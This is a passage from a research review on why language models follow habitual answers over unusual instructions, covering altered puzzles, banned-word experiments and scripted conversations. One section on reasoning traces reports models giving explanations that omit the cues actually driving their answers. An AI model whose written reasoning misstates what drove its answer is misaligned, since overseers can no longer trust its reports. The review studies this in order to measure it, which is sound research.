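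The correction, prior-aware decoding, works on any prompt that divides cleanly into an instruction and the rest. It amplifies the instruction's contribution to the logits, and α sets how much. One test prompt begins "View number as text. Do not perform computation" and then asks for the first digit of 23+63. The instructed answer is 2, and the habitual answer is 8, the first digit of 86.

Suppose the logit of "2" is 4 below that of "8" without the instruction and 1 below it with the instruction. The instruction has then raised the logit of "2" by 3 relative to that of "8". With α set to 1, the correction adds another 3, so the logit of "2" ends up 2 above that of "8", and the probability of "2" in a choice between the two rises from 27% to 88%.

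The 44 model-task pairs in their experiments came from 11 models and four sets of tasks, three of them from the same contest as Memo Trap. The median gain of 40%, which their introduction describes as absolute, is relative to the starting score. With α set to 2, the median gain in their published results is about 12 percentage points. Some gains were much larger, such as Mistral 7B's rise from 55.7% to 87.2% on questions that redefine a word or symbol. Three pairs did not improve. In two of them, the instruction had already changed the model's output more than it changed any other model's on that task, so there may not have been much of a strong prior to correct.

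On the redefinition questions, adding the instruction moved the output probabilities by an average distance of only 0.12, but amplifying that difference produced the instructed answer much more often. This is evidence against a complete misreading, in which nothing would favour the instructed answer, but the model could have either represented the task weakly or suppressed it. Douglas and colleagues did not test Memo Trap, although its prompts would be easy to divide.

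They also describe an error GPT-4o made in September 2024. Asked for the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, it left out 13 but included 26. Leaving out 13 shows that the instruction had some effect, so the model had not read the task as simply counting to 30. It may have stopped applying the exception as the familiar sequence went on, or it may have read the exception as covering only 13.

### Newer models

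Later models do not fit the decline with size well. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini became more accurate as their reasoning grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, but lengthening the reasoning further made little difference. Accuracy stayed flat or rose on most of the other tests from the contest.

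Familiar material could still mislead these models when the question was trivial. One item states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. In their reasoning traces, the models often began by noting that the problem resembled the birthday paradox, then applied the mathematics for it. When Gema and colleagues added more irrelevant puzzles to the prompt, accuracy tended to rise, most clearly in o3. They attribute this to the paradox becoming harder to recognise. A less recognisable paradox would no longer suggest the wrong task, but it would also be less likely to trigger a memorised solution.

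The small-model experiments in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* measure overrides more directly. They cover five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with extended reasoning turned off. The instructions are to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. The failure rate is the share of items on which the model repeats its correct answer when told to do otherwise, counting only items it answers correctly under the ordinary instruction.

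On the multiple-choice questions, the smallest model failed on 71% to 96% of these items, depending on the dataset, and the largest failed on 0.5% to 4%. Failure rates on sentiment fell similarly with model size. The trend was less regular for arithmetic, where the failure rate on one dataset rose from 5% in the 9-billion-parameter model to 18% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Overall, larger models followed the unusual instruction more often, the reverse of the original Memo Trap trend.

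Wording mattered most in the middle of the range. When the 9-billion-parameter model had to reverse the sentiment labels of financial sentences, its failure rate over three wordings averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Given that spread, the model must have failed on fewer than a tenth of the items with one wording and more than eight-tenths with another. All three wordings are clear instructions to give the opposite label. As with the differently worded Stroop prompts, the scores do not show whether the better wording clarified the task or strengthened the instructed answer.

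### Puzzles that models turn back into the originals

Unlike Memo Trap's two probabilities, a reasoning trace can show which task a model appears to be working on. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a test called ReasoningTrap from 164 altered problems: 34 from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 50 from a standard collection called MATH500, and 80 from ten classic puzzles. For the mathematics, GPT-4o-mini proposed five changes to each of 220 problems. A stronger model and a human checker then kept 84 of the 1,100 results.

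The changes make most of the puzzles trivial. In one, the task is to measure three gallons of water with four jugs, one of which holds exactly three gallons. Jang and colleagues ran each question 16 times and compared models in pairs, one with extended reasoning and one without. The table gives error rates for five of the pairs.

| Model | Puzzles, without reasoning | Puzzles, with reasoning | Altered AIME, without reasoning | Altered AIME, with reasoning |
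|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 63% | 57% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 46% | 49% | 54% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 34% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 47% | 49% | 53% |

Qwen3-32B with reasoning failed only 27% of the time on the original AIME problems. Reasoning does not always hurt performance on altered puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), 11 models also did much worse on altered puzzles than on the originals, but prompting them to think in a structured way reliably improved their results without closing the gap.

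The mathematics scores probably overstate the number of overrides, because some answers in the answer key are wrong. One of the six published sample problems asks for every real x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would be marked wrong. Another asks for the least value of a sum that has none, because the sum can approach its lower limit without reaching it. The puzzles are better evidence, since a model that can solve competition problems can surely solve a puzzle that only requires filling a three-gallon jug.

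Jang and colleagues conclude that the models understand the conditions and override them, which is close to the suppressed-desire account. As evidence, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the altered problem. On the puzzles, 96% of Qwen3-32B's traces passed, yet only 38% of the passing runs reached the right answer. But a trace passed if any part of it resembled any step of the correct solution, so a model could pass by mentioning the right reading and then rejecting it. The pass rate therefore shows that the model usually considered the altered problem, but not that it settled on that reading.

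They also measured when the familiar solution took over, by checking whether each paragraph of the reasoning was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. A model that had initially misread the problem should have followed the original solution from the start. The growth suggests a later change, although this could have been a change in how the model interpreted the task.

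### Three ways to lose a condition

Jang and colleagues describe three recurring patterns in these traces. In the first, interpretation overload, the model considers several readings of a clear condition and departs from the plain one. Their altered Fibonacci rabbit puzzle seems to be an example. In the original, mature pairs of rabbits breed every month, and the task is to count the pairs. Their version describes the first pair as "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth.

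Taken at face value, this favours the misidentified-task account. The model found the right reading, rejected it and then correctly solved the problem it had substituted. But the familiar solution may have influenced which reading it chose, in which case a strong habit caused the misidentification.

The second pattern, input distrust, in which the model treats the user's wording as a typing or translation error, favours the misidentified-task account more clearly. When a prompt stated that "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", referring to the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, a model treated the statement as a typo and gave the usual solution. It had registered the words but inferred that the user meant something else. That inference was poor here but is reasonable in general, because users do make mistakes and rarely set altered versions of famous puzzles.

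In the third pattern, partial instruction attention, the model uses some conditions and neglects others. One altered problem makes z a positive real number, but models treat it as a complex number of modulus 4, as in the familiar version. This pattern is the hardest to assign to one account. If the condition never affected the model's idea of the task, the misidentified-task account is right. If the model restates the condition in its trace and then ignores it without giving a reason, that would look more like a suppressed desire, or like the goal neglect that Duncan and colleagues found in people.

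Two further experiments test these readings on Qwen3-32B. In the first, Jang and colleagues added hints that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the model had to follow the instructions. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint. Distrust of the input may therefore explain some of the errors, but most remained. The hints both clarified the task and insisted that the model comply, so even the improvement is not clear evidence of a misreading.

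The second experiment cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose to 51%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 73% to 29%. The model could evidently reach many of the right answers early but abandoned them as it kept reasoning. This suggests that it often understood the altered task at first, but it doesn't show whether the model later reinterpreted the task or a habit of solving the familiar version grew stronger. By contrast, more reasoning helped OpenAI's o4-mini, whose accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% at low effort to 38.5% at high effort.

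### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Traces often leave out what influenced the answer, but all of this treats them as a record of how the model reached it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models that rely on a hint mention it less than 20% of the time. The model may therefore have encoded the condition that z is real even if its trace never mentions it.

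A trace can also contain a justification that played no part in the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which the prompt favoured certain answers, for example by attributing them to an authority. The models followed these cues and gave explanations that never mentioned them. Similarly, a model already inclined to give the Tower of Hanoi solution might write "this must be a typo" to make the solution fit. The habit would then have produced the remark, and the trace would make an override look like a misreading. Other work cited in *Lie to Me* found that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, meaning that their explanations better matched what drove their answers. That work tested only hints about what the user believed.

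How much a reasoning trace affects the answer varies widely with the model and the task. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) altered one step of a trace, deleted everything after it and measured how far the logit margin for the correct answer fell. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost more than 96% of their margin. On a logic task, Llama lost 84%, but Gemma-2-9B's margin grew by about half. Gemma had answered 99% of those questions correctly, so it evidently did not need the reasoning it wrote.

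Gemma also failed every item in a bracket-matching task, although a probe could read the current nesting depth from its activations 82% of the time. So the activations can contain the right information even when the written reasoning is useless and the answer is wrong.

A trace is better evidence for what it contains than for what it omits. The model's own trace is part of its input as it writes, so once the trace includes the claim that the rabbits will never breed, that claim is available for every later step. A researcher can test whether a particular remark mattered by editing the trace. To test the Tower of Hanoi remark, the researcher would replace the sentence about a typo with a neutral one of similar length and let the model continue. If the model solves the altered puzzle, the mistaken inference was probably responsible for the error. If it still returns to the usual solution, the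 remark was not needed to produce the error. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help researchers choose which part of the trace to edit. It translates the model's computation at each token into words and uses the result to locate where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

### What a worked example changes

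Worked examples correct the behaviour itself, which seems to avoid the need for traces, but their success doesn't show that the model had only misunderstood the request. If one altered proverb is enough to make a model write "heavy", the example may have worked by showing that the user wants a changed ending, or by giving the model a recent changed ending to imitate, or both.

The random example raised the score of PaLM's largest version on Memo Trap from 40.2% to 57.8%, a net gain of about 18 items per hundred. The model may have misread those items until the example corrected it. Or it may have already understood them, and the example made the instructed ending more probable than the familiar one. The scoring records only which of the two endings is more probable, so a small shift would be enough to change the result wherever they were close.

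Researchers can separate these effects by clarifying the task as far as possible before showing an example. They add statements such as "This exercise collects new endings for old sayings" and "The instruction gives the last word of the new version" until further statements no longer change the score. The model should also be able to name the required last word when asked. Once both conditions are met, the researchers add a worked example based on a different saying. The example can reveal little more about the task at this stage, so any further improvement probably comes from strengthening the instructed answer.

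Suppose the model chooses the instructed word for 95% of unfamiliar openings, such as "The parcel on the table was rather", but for only 40% of proverbs. If it misreads the request when given a proverb, the statements alone should bring its score on proverbs close to 95%, and the example should add almost nothing. If it understands the request but completes the proverb out of habit, the statements should leave the score near 40% and the example should raise it.

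The model might still treat the statements as unreliable, as some models did with the altered puzzles, and an example might correct this where a statement did not. To check for this, the researcher can put the same example before the unfamiliar openings, which have no competing proverb, and measure how much it increases the margin in favour of the instructed word. A similar increase on the proverbs would suggest that strengthening accounts for the whole effect, while a much larger one would suggest that the example was still correcting a misreading.

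For altered puzzles, an unfamiliar story serves the same purpose as an unfamiliar opening. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses this design for puzzles about what people know of one another's knowledge, with three classic stories and four new ones that have the same logical structure. An altered rabbit puzzle could be paired with a version about machines that never copy themselves. If a model solved the machine version and failed the rabbit version, the failure would count as an override, and the researcher could then add the clarifying statements and the worked example to both.

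## Forbidden words

Some instructions forbid the habitual answer without supplying another. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France but ban the word "Paris". The habitual answer is then "Paris", and the instructed answer is any suitable response that avoids the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave 2,500 questions of this kind to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers.

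The questions were idioms, facts, common-sense statements, descriptive sentences and surreal scenes, 500 of each, with one word left blank. In "Spill the ___", the missing word is "beans". A second language model answered every candidate question without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the questions it answered with that word. Qwen then received each question in two forms. The baseline asked for exactly one English word, and the other added a ban, such as "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each question with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared.

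### Semantic pressure

Rana's measure of the habit's strength is semantic pressure, written P₀. It is the probability that the model's first word is the forbidden one when there is no ban:

P₀ = Σᵥ P(v | prompt) · P(word ends | prompt, v)

Here v runs over the spellings of the word, with and without capitals or a leading space. The second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". Rana chose the questions to cover the whole range of pressure, but few fell in the middle.

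| Semantic pressure | Questions | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

The curve gives a violation rate of 5% at a pressure of 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. So even when the model would almost certainly have said the word without the ban, the ban worked slightly more often than not. The curve follows the averages closely but predicts single questions poorly, because two questions with the same pressure can have very different violation rates.

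Under the suppressed-desire account, violations rise with pressure because a stronger habit overrides the instruction more often. Misreading could also produce much of this trend. Suppose the model overlooked the ban in 46% of questions at every pressure and obeyed it in the rest. The forbidden word would then appear in 46% of the answers that would have contained it without the ban. The violation rate would be 14% at a pressure of 0.3, 23% at 0.5, 32% at 0.7 and 44% at 0.95. Only the 32% figure is far from the observed rate.

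### How far the ban lowers the word's probability

Rana calls the word's probability under the ban P₁ and measures suppression as P₀ − P₁. To compare outcomes, Rana took the model's answer when it always picks the most probable token, and counted a question as a failure if that answer contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

For questions with a pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. The drop was also smaller for failures in every other range of pressure, and the average difference between successes and failures at equal pressure was 0.63.

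Part of this gap comes from the way Rana sorted the questions. A failure is a question on which the forbidden word stayed the most probable answer, so P₁ has to be high. For example, a set of questions might all have a pressure of 0.95, with the ban moving P₁ to values spread evenly between 0 and 0.95. If the forbidden word stays the most probable answer whenever P₁ is above 0.5, average suppression will be about 0.23 in failures and 0.70 in successes, even though the two groups differ only in the value P₁ happened to take. Rana acknowledges that the definition accounts for some of the difference.

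The real gap at high pressure, 0.71, is wider than the 0.47 in this example, so the ban seems to have either almost completely removed the word or left it much more likely than its rivals. A model that sometimes read the ban correctly and sometimes missed it would be expected to produce this all-or-nothing pattern. Two competing tendencies can also produce it, because a difference of a few logits is enough to push a probability close to 0 or 1. If the forbidden word has a single rival, a lead of 3 logits gives it a probability of 95%, and a deficit of 3 gives it 5%.

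Averaging over all the questions in a range avoids the sorting problem. In Rana's group figures, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 at high pressure. At pressures below 0.2, it made almost no difference on average and, if anything, raised the probability slightly.

### The last six layers

With the logit lens, the forbidden word has almost no probability until layer 22 (Rana numbers the layers from 0 to 27). Without the ban, its probability then rises similarly in high-pressure failures and successes, to 0.94 and 0.93. With the ban, it rises to 0.86 in failures, but in successes it peaks around layer 25 and falls to 0.22. These figures cover only the word's first token, which other words can share, so they differ somewhat from the whole-word probabilities.

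In each layer, a feed-forward network processes what attention has brought in. Rana multiplied the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network by the output matrix's entry for the forbidden word to measure how many logits each adds to the word or subtracts from it. At layer 27, on high-pressure questions with the ban, the feed-forward network added 12.4 logits in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference between failures and successes therefore came from the feed-forward network.

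Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in successes and failures, so the habit was about equally strong in both, and a stronger habit seems unlikely to explain the failures. The two groups differed only when the ban was present. Because a feed-forward network works on whatever earlier layers have written to the residual stream, its smaller push in successes may itself be an effect of the ban. In failures, the instruction seems to have too weak an effect, which could mean that the model misread it, encoded it weakly or did not carry it through to the answer.

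Attention weights do little to distinguish between these explanations. At the position where it answers, the model attended to the ban and the question about as much when it failed as when it succeeded. This is only weak evidence against the idea that it skipped over the ban, because attention weights show which tokens the model attends to, not what information it takes from them.

An older experiment suggests that a working suppression mechanism is poor evidence that a model has read the task correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete factual statements truthfully without using a forbidden word. Of the 1,057 components they examined, 35 were enough to reproduce the suppression, and 28 of those were attention heads. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California"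 96.3% of the time. When the prompt instead opened with "You are an obedient assistant from California", that fell to 17.7%, because some of the heads suppressed "California" even though it was not forbidden.

### Taking the ban's effect away

Rana also used activation patching on 125 failures and 125 successes. In a run with the ban, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the position where the model chooses its answer, with the residual stream from the same question without the ban. Replacements up to layer 17 changed almost nothing, since later layers could still read the ban from other positions. In successes, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In failures, it lowered the probability, with the largest drop, 0.15, at layer 24.

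The second result is the opposite of what removing a ban's effect should do, and it occurs because in many of these failures the ban had raised the word's probability. If a ban raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, restoring the original activations lowers it again. Such cases are also overrepresented in the patching sample, because Rana drew equal numbers from each range of pressure. Questions with a pressure below 0.2 make up 10% of all failures and those with a pressure of at least 0.8 make up 70%, but each group makes up 20% of the patched failures. In the high-pressure failures, the patch at the last layer would raise the probability from about 0.86 to 0.94.

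The figures for layer 27 add little, since replacing the last layer's output reproduces the answer without the ban. In failures, the drop had reached its full size by layer 24, but in successes most of the increase came only at layers 26 and 27. The ban may therefore promote the word at earlier layers than it suppresses it, although the failures and successes involved different questions.

This kind of patching removes the instruction, but a test of the two accounts has to insert the instructed task into a run where the model failed. That may be difficult when the instruction is a ban. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built steering vectors from the difference between prompts with and without an instruction. The vector for leaving out a word made that word more likely, so they built a vector for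 including the word and subtracted it, which had the intended effect. Copying activations from a run where the model obeyed a ban into one where it didn't might likewise transfer the mention of the word without the prohibition. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, had a related difficulty. Their function vectors could make a model pick out the negating word in a sentence, but worked much less well for identifying which part of the sentence it negates.

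### Priming by naming the word

Rana considers whether a ban fails because it names the forbidden word. One sign of this is that the word becomes more probable under the ban, which happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. This is a better sign than the model attending more to the word than to "Do not", which happened in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, and so does not explain why a ban fails. Only the corrected version of the paper compares attention in failures with attention in successes.

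The effect is largest at low pressure, where the word's probability starts below 0.2. In the 62 failures there, the ban raised that probability by 0.41 on average. The definition of failure probably explains most of this rise, although Rana argues that it does not explain it. A word that starts this low nearly always has to gain probability to become the top answer, so almost any failure will show a rise. The evidence for priming is that these failures happened at all, in 62 of 1,004 questions.

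Even those may not be due to the naming alone. The baseline prompt contains neither a ban nor the word, so the comparison combines the effects of both. Wang and colleagues compared a ban on the right answer with a ban on a wrong one, such as "Florida" for the Golden Gate Bridge. Both prompts contain a ban, but only one names the right answer. To isolate priming, researchers would still need a prompt that mentions "Paris" without forbidding it.

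Mann and colleagues' main measure of rebound has a different limitation. It compares the forbidden word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of filler text. The word could be more likely soon after the ban because it was mentioned recently, even if forbidding it had no effect.

In more open tasks, a ban works even though it names the forbidden word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* tested Llama-3.1-8B on scene descriptions. The model mentioned the target concept in 10% of descriptions when the prompt did not bring it up, and in none when the prompt banned it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related ones. Gemma-3-4b avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt did not mention them, and in 91.2%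 when the prompt listed them. Both tasks leave a model many other things to say, whereas most of Rana's questions have only one good answer.

In the same game, gpt-oss-20b complied 72.2% of the time without written reasoning and 97.4% with it. Rana's model had to answer in one word, so it could not reason first.

### Three groups of failures

Rana divides the 624 failures by how the ban affected the word's probability. The probability rose in 27.2% of them, fell by more than 0.1 in 39.9%, and stayed the same or fell by up to 0.1 in the remaining 32.9%.

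Where the probability rose, neither account has much direct support. The model may have misread the mention of "Paris" as a clue to the answer the user expected. Or priming may have outweighed a tendency to avoid the word, as the suppressed-desire account would require, but the rise itself is not evidence of such a tendency. Priming could also produce the rise without a misreading or a tendency to avoid the word. At low pressure the word was not the habitual answer, so those failures are overrides only in the sense that the context favoured the word. The group probably also includes some questions where nothing important happened, because even a tiny rise counts, and running the same prompt in a different batch typically shifted probabilities by about 0.003.

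The failures where the probability fell by more than 0.1 fit the suppressed-desire account best, because the ban made the word less likely but the model still said it. The drop rules out a complete misreading but not uncertainty about the task. If the model assigned a 70% chance that the user wanted the ordinary answer, and would say the word 95% of the time in that case and never otherwise, the word's probability would fall from 0.95 to about 0.67. Rana would count this as real suppression that was too weak, even though the drop came only from uncertainty about what the user wanted.

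When the probability hardly changed, the model behaved much as if the ban were absent, as the misidentified-task account predicts. Such a misreading would be understandable, because the ban forbids the question's only correct answer, and the model might have concluded that the user cared more about the answer. But a small change in probability can hide a large effect when the word starts near certainty. A fall from 0.999 to 0.95 belongs in this group, yet it cuts the word's odds from 999:1 to 19:1. Some of these failures may therefore involve as much opposition to the word as those in the previous group. Sorting the failures by the change in log-odds would show how many.

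### Measuring the inferred task

Rana measured the probability of the forbidden word throughout but never measured which task the model had inferred, so the results don't show, for any of the three groups, whether the model misread the task or failed to act on it. The results also come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may fail less often or for other reasons.

Probes from other work do not fill the gap. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* that activations could predict whether a model would comply before it had written anything, including with bans on keywords. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) found in *How LLMs Follow Instructions* that probes on nine tasks, including one that required leaving out a given word, were close to chance until the response began. Some of the disagreement may come from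 the data, since Rocchetti and Ferrara drew partly on existing datasets, and a model's activations cannot predict a response the model did not write. Both teams trained their probes to separate success from failure, so a probe could succeed by detecting a weak instruction, a strong habit or a misreading.

Detecting the negation in an instruction would not guarantee that a model obeys it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied descriptions such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, they could decode "not" from the negated phrase almost perfectly by layer 4, yet the model preferred the right answer on only about half of the negated prompts. Switching off attention in the later layers raised that share to 68%. The model had registered the negation, but later processing worked against it. These prompts were descriptions, so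 the result may not apply to instructions.

The decoding test needs a probe that distinguishes between two tasks that mention the same word, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" and "You may use the word 'Paris'". The researcher would train the probe on low-pressure questions where the model obeys the ban, then apply it to high-pressure ones. Both steps would use layers before 22, where the answer has not yet appeared in the logit lens, so the probe is less likely to be detecting the word the model is about to say.

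The researcher should then group the questions by the probe's reading and compare violation rates at equal pressure. Grouping them by whether the model failed would define the groups by the quantity being compared. If the model misreads the task, violations should be common where the probe detects permission to use the word and rare where it clearly detects a ban. If a stronger habit overrides the instruction, violations should remain common even where the probe clearly detects a ban, and become more frequent as pressure rises.

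## An instruction against a run of contrary examples

In the experiments with banned words, the habit came from training, but a conversation can also create one. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models a simple instruction and then a scripted transcript in which the assistant kept doing something else.

In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". Between 1 and 50 scripted exchanges follow. In each, the user asks a factual question, the assistant answers "EU", and the user moves on without comment. The model then answers one more question on its own. "EU" takes the place of the habitual answer, but only the context favours it, since nothing in training makes "EU" the natural reply to a question about the atomic number of carbon.

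Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length, and always took the model's most probable next token. Five of the instructions asked for a fixed word or sentence. Eight asked for a full response, such as a Russian translation of the question after scripted turns in French, or JavaScript code after scripted turns in Python. For seven of the models, the table gives compliance (the share of final answers that followed the instruction), averaged over all lengths.

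| Model | Fixed answers | Full responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Mean of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

On fixed answers, four models complied at most half the time after a single scripted turn, while Llama 3.3 still complied 95% of the time after 50 turns. Half of the conversation lengths were eight turns or fewer, so the averages weight short conversations heavily. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

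The figures for GPT-5.2 vary because the comparisons use different configurations. The 10% is for the version without written reasoning, while the version with reasoning complied with 64% of the fixed-answer instructions. In a separate test, which used only the "USA" instruction and sampled the answers at random, it complied 73% of the time. Camassa and Shiller also report 17% for a version without reasoning, apparently the same configuration as the 10%.

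Inability is an unlikely cause of the failures, because the instruction was very simple. Scores on two standard tests, of hard science questions and instruction following, also did not predict compliance on fixed answers. A misreading is more plausible, because the user asked for "USA", repeatedly received "EU" and never objected. A reader of the transcript could reasonably conclude that "EU" was acceptable.

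Each added scripted turn supplies a contrary example and also moves the instruction further back. Distance alone can matter. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, inserted ordinary chat between an instruction to answer only in English and a later, lower-priority request for French. Gemma-4-31B kept to English 61.7% of the time after one such exchange and never after eight. But distance explains little in models that stopped following the instruction within three short turns. Distance should also reduce the advantage of full responses, because they are longer and push the instruction further back.

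Under the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas, compliance could hold steady as scripted turns accumulate, then drop suddenly and level off. Suppose the pattern's log-odds start at −2 and the evidence for it grows with the square root of the number of turns. The pattern overtakes the instruction after 4 turns if the evidence has a weight of 1, and after 16 if it has a weight of 0.5. A modest difference in weight could therefore lead two models, or two kinds of answer, to switch to the pattern after very different numbers of turns.

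Training can affect whether a model follows the instruction or the examples. Training OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on comparisons between better and worse responses raised its compliance on fixed answers after one scripted turn from 43% to 85%. By 16 turns, compliance had fallen to zero both with and without this training. The training may have taught the model that an instruction applies to the whole conversation, or it may have strengthened the model's tendency to obey.

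### Telling the model about the script

If the scripted answers mislead a model about what the user wants, telling it where they came from should help. Camassa and Shiller tried this on six models with the "USA" instruction, sampling 15 answers at each length. In an added hint, they told each model that the user would hardcode the assistant's answers to "EU" and stop at some point, and that it should "take care to always" answer "USA".

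| Model | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | .14 | .54 |
| Gemma-3 27B | .08 | .35 |
| GPT-5.2 | .73 | .90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .37 | .46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .07 | .11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | .52 |

Five of the six models complied more often with the hint, but the mean gain across all of them was .08 (95% interval −.25 to .41). Without Llama, the mean gain would be .19.

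Llama's fall is unlikely to be noise from a small sample, although Camassa and Shiller suggest that it is. There were 15 answers at each length, and even 15 in total would give the .52 a standard error of only about .13. The hint may have misled Llama instead. According to the hint, the assistant's answers will be "EU" until the hardcoding stops, but nothing in the conversation marks the point where it stops, so a model could conclude that "EU" was still the expected answer.

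The hint removed 63% of GPT-5.2's failures, 47% of the smaller Gemma's and 4% of Gemini's. If a model had failed only because it took the scripted answers as a sign of what the user wanted, the hint should have removed most of its failures. This explanation fits GPT-5.2 fairly well. Gemini kept answering "EU" almost every time, so it either ignored the hint or failed for some other reason.

Like the hints added to the altered puzzles, this one combines an explanation of the situation with a demand for compliance, so it is also unclear why GPT-5.2 improved. Researchers could measure how much the explanation contributed by testing the hint without its last sentence, and the last sentence alone.

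### Instructions that agree with trained values

Some of the fixed instructions involve sentences that models learned to say in training. In one pair, the model has to say "I love being helpful" after scripted turns of "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. In another, the two sentences are "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Across both pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 complied at a rate of .87 when instructed to say the sentence that training favours and .06 when instructed to say the other.

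On the misidentified-task account, Opus weighed each instruction against what users usually want. A user who asks for "The earth is round" probably means it, so the scripted claims that it is flat look like errors. A user who asks for "The earth is flat" may have made a slip, so the scripted claims that it is round look like a correction the user accepted. On the suppressed-desire account, Opus understood both requests equally well, but its trained tendency to say true and friendly things supported the instruction in the first case and the pattern in the second.

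Opus's average of .49 over all five fixed instructions implies a rate of about .60 for "USA", where training favours neither side. From that rate, agreement with training raised compliance by about .27, and disagreement lowered it by about .54. The drop was larger partly because compliance had less room to rise, but Opus may also have been reluctant to write the false or hostile sentence whatever the scripted turns contained. Camassa and Shiller ran no conversations without scripted turns, so their results do not show how often Opus would write "The earth is flat" without them.

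Each comparison also changes both the instruction and the pattern at once. A cleaner design would ask for "The earth is flat" after scripted turns of "EU". If Opus still failed to comply, reluctance to state a falsehood would be a likely cause. If it complied, the original failures would depend on having the true sentence as the alternative.

Opus is an extreme case, accounting for about half of the average gap of 12 percentage points between the two kinds of instruction across the 13 models. Its gap shrank to 1 point when the task was to express a liking or dislike of helpfulness in a full answer. In that format, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 complied 51 points more often when instructed to express dislike rather than liking. A trained value that pushed equally hard on every output would not produce such different results in the two formats, and neither would a fixed belief about what users want.

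### Copying

A model could also answer "EU" by copying, without inferring anything about the task. One known mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Every assistant turn in the scripted conversations has begun with "EU", so such a head would make "EU" more likely when the next turn starts. *Llama See, Llama Do* describes a more general effect, contextual entrainment, which makes words already in the prompt more likely even when the text before them isn't repeated. The instruction gives "USA" some of this boost too, but "EU" appears up to 50 times.

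Full responses are harder to copy word for word, but most of them also require the model to engage with the question. Camassa and Shiller separated these two features with further tests on three models. In a classification task, the model has to read each question to label it "science" or "humanities", but the answer in every scripted turn before it was "economics". In a random-facts task, the model has to write one to three sentences about animals after scripted passages about geography, or the reverse. It can ignore the question, but the scripted answers all differ.

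| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | .08 | .10 | .99 |
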